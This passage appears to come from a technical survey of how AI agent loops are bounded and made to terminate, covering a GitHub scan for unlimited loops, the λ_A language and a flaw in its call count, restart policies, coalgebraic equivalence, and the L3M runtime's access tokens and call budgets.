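assistant messages =
    Vis (AskModel messages) (λ reply →
    if reply is empty
      then assistant (messages ++ ["Respond with a real output."])
      else Ret reply)
```

If the model keeps returning nothing, the assistant keeps sending requests, each with a longer list of messages. A guardedness checker would accept this definition because every round makes a visible request, but the user may never get a reply. Productivity guarantees that the assistant will make its next request to the model, but the user also needs a limit on the number of requests before each reply.

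Hou and colleagues built a tool that looks for such loops in source code, including loops hidden inside agent frameworks, which are libraries that supply much of the loop. They ran it on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, and it reported 74 loops. Manual review found no effective limit in the code for 68 of them, in 47 projects, though this does not mean that anyone saw those agents run forever. The other six had limits that were hard to spot, such as a counter outside the loop.

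Fewer than 1% of the projects searched are affected, but the count is a minimum. A review of alerts from two other methods found seven loops that the tool had missed. The tool also uses a language model to filter its candidates, and two repeat runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

The definition excludes agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code, so it mostly doesn't cover useless repetition. Hou and colleagues also exclude network flooding, exhaustion of the underlying infrastructure, malicious changes to a framework, and "sponge" attacks, which use prompts designed to make the model do as much computation as possible.

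### Counting the rounds in λ_A

Giving every loop a limit would remove these failures. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, describes a small typed language for agents in which the only loop is `fix n`, where n is a number fixed in advance. In the notation used here, its rules are:

```
fix 0     body x = x
fix (n+1) body x = body (fix n body) x
```

The body receives the current input and a function it can use to call itself. Each nested call gets a smaller number than the call that made it, so the loop must end if every model and tool call returns. In a typical agent, the body calls the model to choose the next step. If the model chooses a tool, the body runs it and calls itself on the result. If the model has finished, the body stops.

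Liu also states that `fix n` unfolds its body at most n times. The proof assumes that a body calls itself at most once per round, but the typing rule doesn't require this. It requires only that the body turn a function from τ to τ into another function from τ to τ, and this body does so:

```
body self x = self (self (model x))
```

With n = 1, the loop calls the model once. With n = 2, it calls the model once and then runs the n = 1 loop twice, which makes three calls, and n = 3 makes seven. In general the count is 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,048,575 for n = 20. In Liu's example, a 20-step agent costs no more than $0.20 at one cent per model call, but with this loop body it would cost more than $10,000.

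The agent still terminates. Liu's count is right for the ordinary agent loops that the accompanying compiler produces, because those loops call themselves at most once per round. A type system that let a body use `self` only once would make the general claim correct. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also attaches a number to each agent call, but defines it as a limit on the depth of nested calls. A depth limit alone doesn't limit the total number of calls, since an agent may start several others at each level.

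The rule for `fix 0` also causes a problem. It returns the current input, so an agent that runs out of rounds returns a value of the same type as a finished answer, and the caller can't tell them apart. A separate result for "out of rounds" would solve this.

Liu then checked 835 agent configuration files from GitHub against rules derived from the language. Of these, 786 (94.1%) lacked something a complete agent needs. That figure overstates the number of incomplete agents, because 441 of the files belong to CrewAI, a framework whose users define tools in Python rather than in the configuration file. Liu also inspected a sample of 50 errors reported in the non-CrewAI files and found that 23 were false alarms, because the missing part was in the code or the environment settings.

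The figures on termination are more informative. Of the 835 files, 483 listed no tool for ending the run:

| What could still stop the agent | Files |
|---|---|
| The framework's own logic | 300 |
| A limit on the number of rounds | 95 |
| Nothing that Liu's checker could find | 88 |

The last row makes up about a tenth of the sample, far more than the share of projects in which Hou and colleagues confirmed an unlimited loop. The two figures come from different samples and different kinds of evidence. A configuration file alone won't show a limit that someone set in Python.

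### Restarting a bounded agent or running it forever

A limit of 20 rounds guarantees that an agent stops, but not that it finishes its task. If a supervising program always restarts the agent, the two together run forever, with no limit on the total number of rounds. The effect of restarting depends on what the new run receives.

If the restarted agent receives the complete log, it behaves exactly like an endless one, apart from the pauses. The proof uses a bisimulation that relates an endless agent with a given log to a restarted agent with the same log and any number of rounds left. Both make the same request, and after the same answer they are related again, since a restart changes only the number of rounds left.

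Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, places such comparisons in a general theory. A coalgebra is a set of states X with a function c : X → F(X), where F describes what one can observe of a state and which states may come next. A step function is one example. A final coalgebra ζ : Z → F(Z) is one into which every coalgebra has exactly one map that respects the steps:

```
beh : X → Z    with    ζ (beh x) = F(beh) (c x)
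```

Informally, Z is the set of complete behaviours. The equation means that observing the behaviour of x for one step gives the same result as taking a step from x and replacing each next state with its behaviour. For servers, `beh` is `unfold step`.

Wang states that a final coalgebra exists for a broad class of F, and that two states are bisimilar exactly when `beh` gives the same result for both. Wang's version concerns a category of transformers, the neural networks inside language models, but the agent comparison needs only the standard version for ordinary sets. Because of this result, comparing two agents one step at a time is enough to show that they behave alike forever.

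Now suppose the new run receives only the original task. The log starts empty, so memory no longer grows from run to run, but the agent also loses its progress. A task that takes 30 rounds will never finish under a limit of 20, however often the supervisor restarts the agent. The agent may also repeat actions with outside effects, such as sending the same email in every run.

A short record of completed work avoids most of this. For example, an agent might have to update 50 files in a loop that marks a file as done only after its tests pass and never removes a mark. A checker can verify that the loop never increases the number of files left, but whether that number ever falls depends on the model. A liveness proof therefore needs an assumption, much like fairness, that as long as files remain, some later run will finish at least one within its 20 rounds. Under that assumption, the agent eventually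 updates all 50.

| Policy | Model calls | Memory | A task that needs more than n rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from the task alone | At most n per run, unlimited in total | Starts afresh | Never finishes |
| Restart from a record of completed work | At most n per run, unlimited in total | The record, plus one run's log | Finishes if the runs keep completing parts of it |
| Endless run with the full log | Unlimited | Grows | Can finish, while the log still fits |

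For an agent that serves people, an endless outer loop around a bounded inner one works better than either policy alone:

```
serve notes = Vis NextTask (λ task → work 20 task notes)

work 0     task notes = Vis (Reply OutOfRounds) (λ _ → serve notes)
work (n+1) task notes =
    Vis (AskModel task notes) (λ action →
    if action is Finish answer
      then Vis (Reply answer) (λ _ → serve notes)
      else Vis (RunTool action) (λ result →
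           work n task (update notes action result)))
```

Every task gets a reply after at most 20 model calls and 20 tool calls, whatever the model answers, provided that each call returns. The proof is an ordinary induction on the number of rounds left. If the reply is `OutOfRounds`, the person who set the task decides whether to continue, and the notes preserve what the agent has learned. A limit on the size of the notes belongs in `update`. The outer loop can run forever without being an infinite agentic loop, since it makes no model or tool calls until someone sends another task.

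### Programs that the model writes as it runs

The agent is guaranteed to reply only if every tool returns, which is harder to ensure when the model writes the tool. In *LACUNA* (2026), the model writes code in each round that may call tools and then call the agent again. Every call has the same return type, so the programmer knows what kind of result to expect if the loop ends, but whether it ends depends on the code the model writes.

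*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime, written in Lean, that places more restrictions on such code. An agent that repeats a procedure, such as searching a folder for unfinished work, can write it as a Lean program, which L3M checks before offering it as a tool. The search then runs without a model call for each file, and the model reads only the summary.

The program's type limits what it can reach. In simplified form, the program has to supply:

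```
footprint : List Access
run       : Tokens → String → Confined footprint String
```

`footprint` lists the kinds of access the program needs, such as reading files or using the network. `run` takes text and produces text, using only the kinds of access on that list. A program that fetches a web page without listing network access therefore doesn't type-check. Access also requires tokens, which specify what the program may reach, such as particular folders and web hosts. Programs can't create tokens, and L3M gives each program only the tokens its agent already holds, so an agent gains no new access by writing a tool.

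L3M also rejects local recursion, `partial`, `unsafe`, `sorry` and any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A program can therefore repeat work only by calling existing functions, such as one that visits every item in a finite list. This should prevent it from looping forever by itself, although Eisenach and colleagues don't list termination among their main guarantees. They proved that an accepted program directly names only permitted functions and constants. They have not proved that the whole loading process confines a malicious program, but they argue that it does and have tested it.

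L3M limits model calls with a total budget instead of a depth limit. Each agent has fuel, counted in model calls, and lends part of it to any agent it starts. If an agent with 100 calls left lends 30 to each of two others, it keeps 40, so the three together can make at most 100 calls however they divide the work. With a budget like this, the λ_A body that calls itself twice would run out of fuel long before its millionth model call. The theorem covers a single round of lending, and Eisenach and colleagues say that extending it to later loans and returns needs a further proof. The person in charge can also choose to set no limit, in which case the run is limited only by what the provider charges for it.
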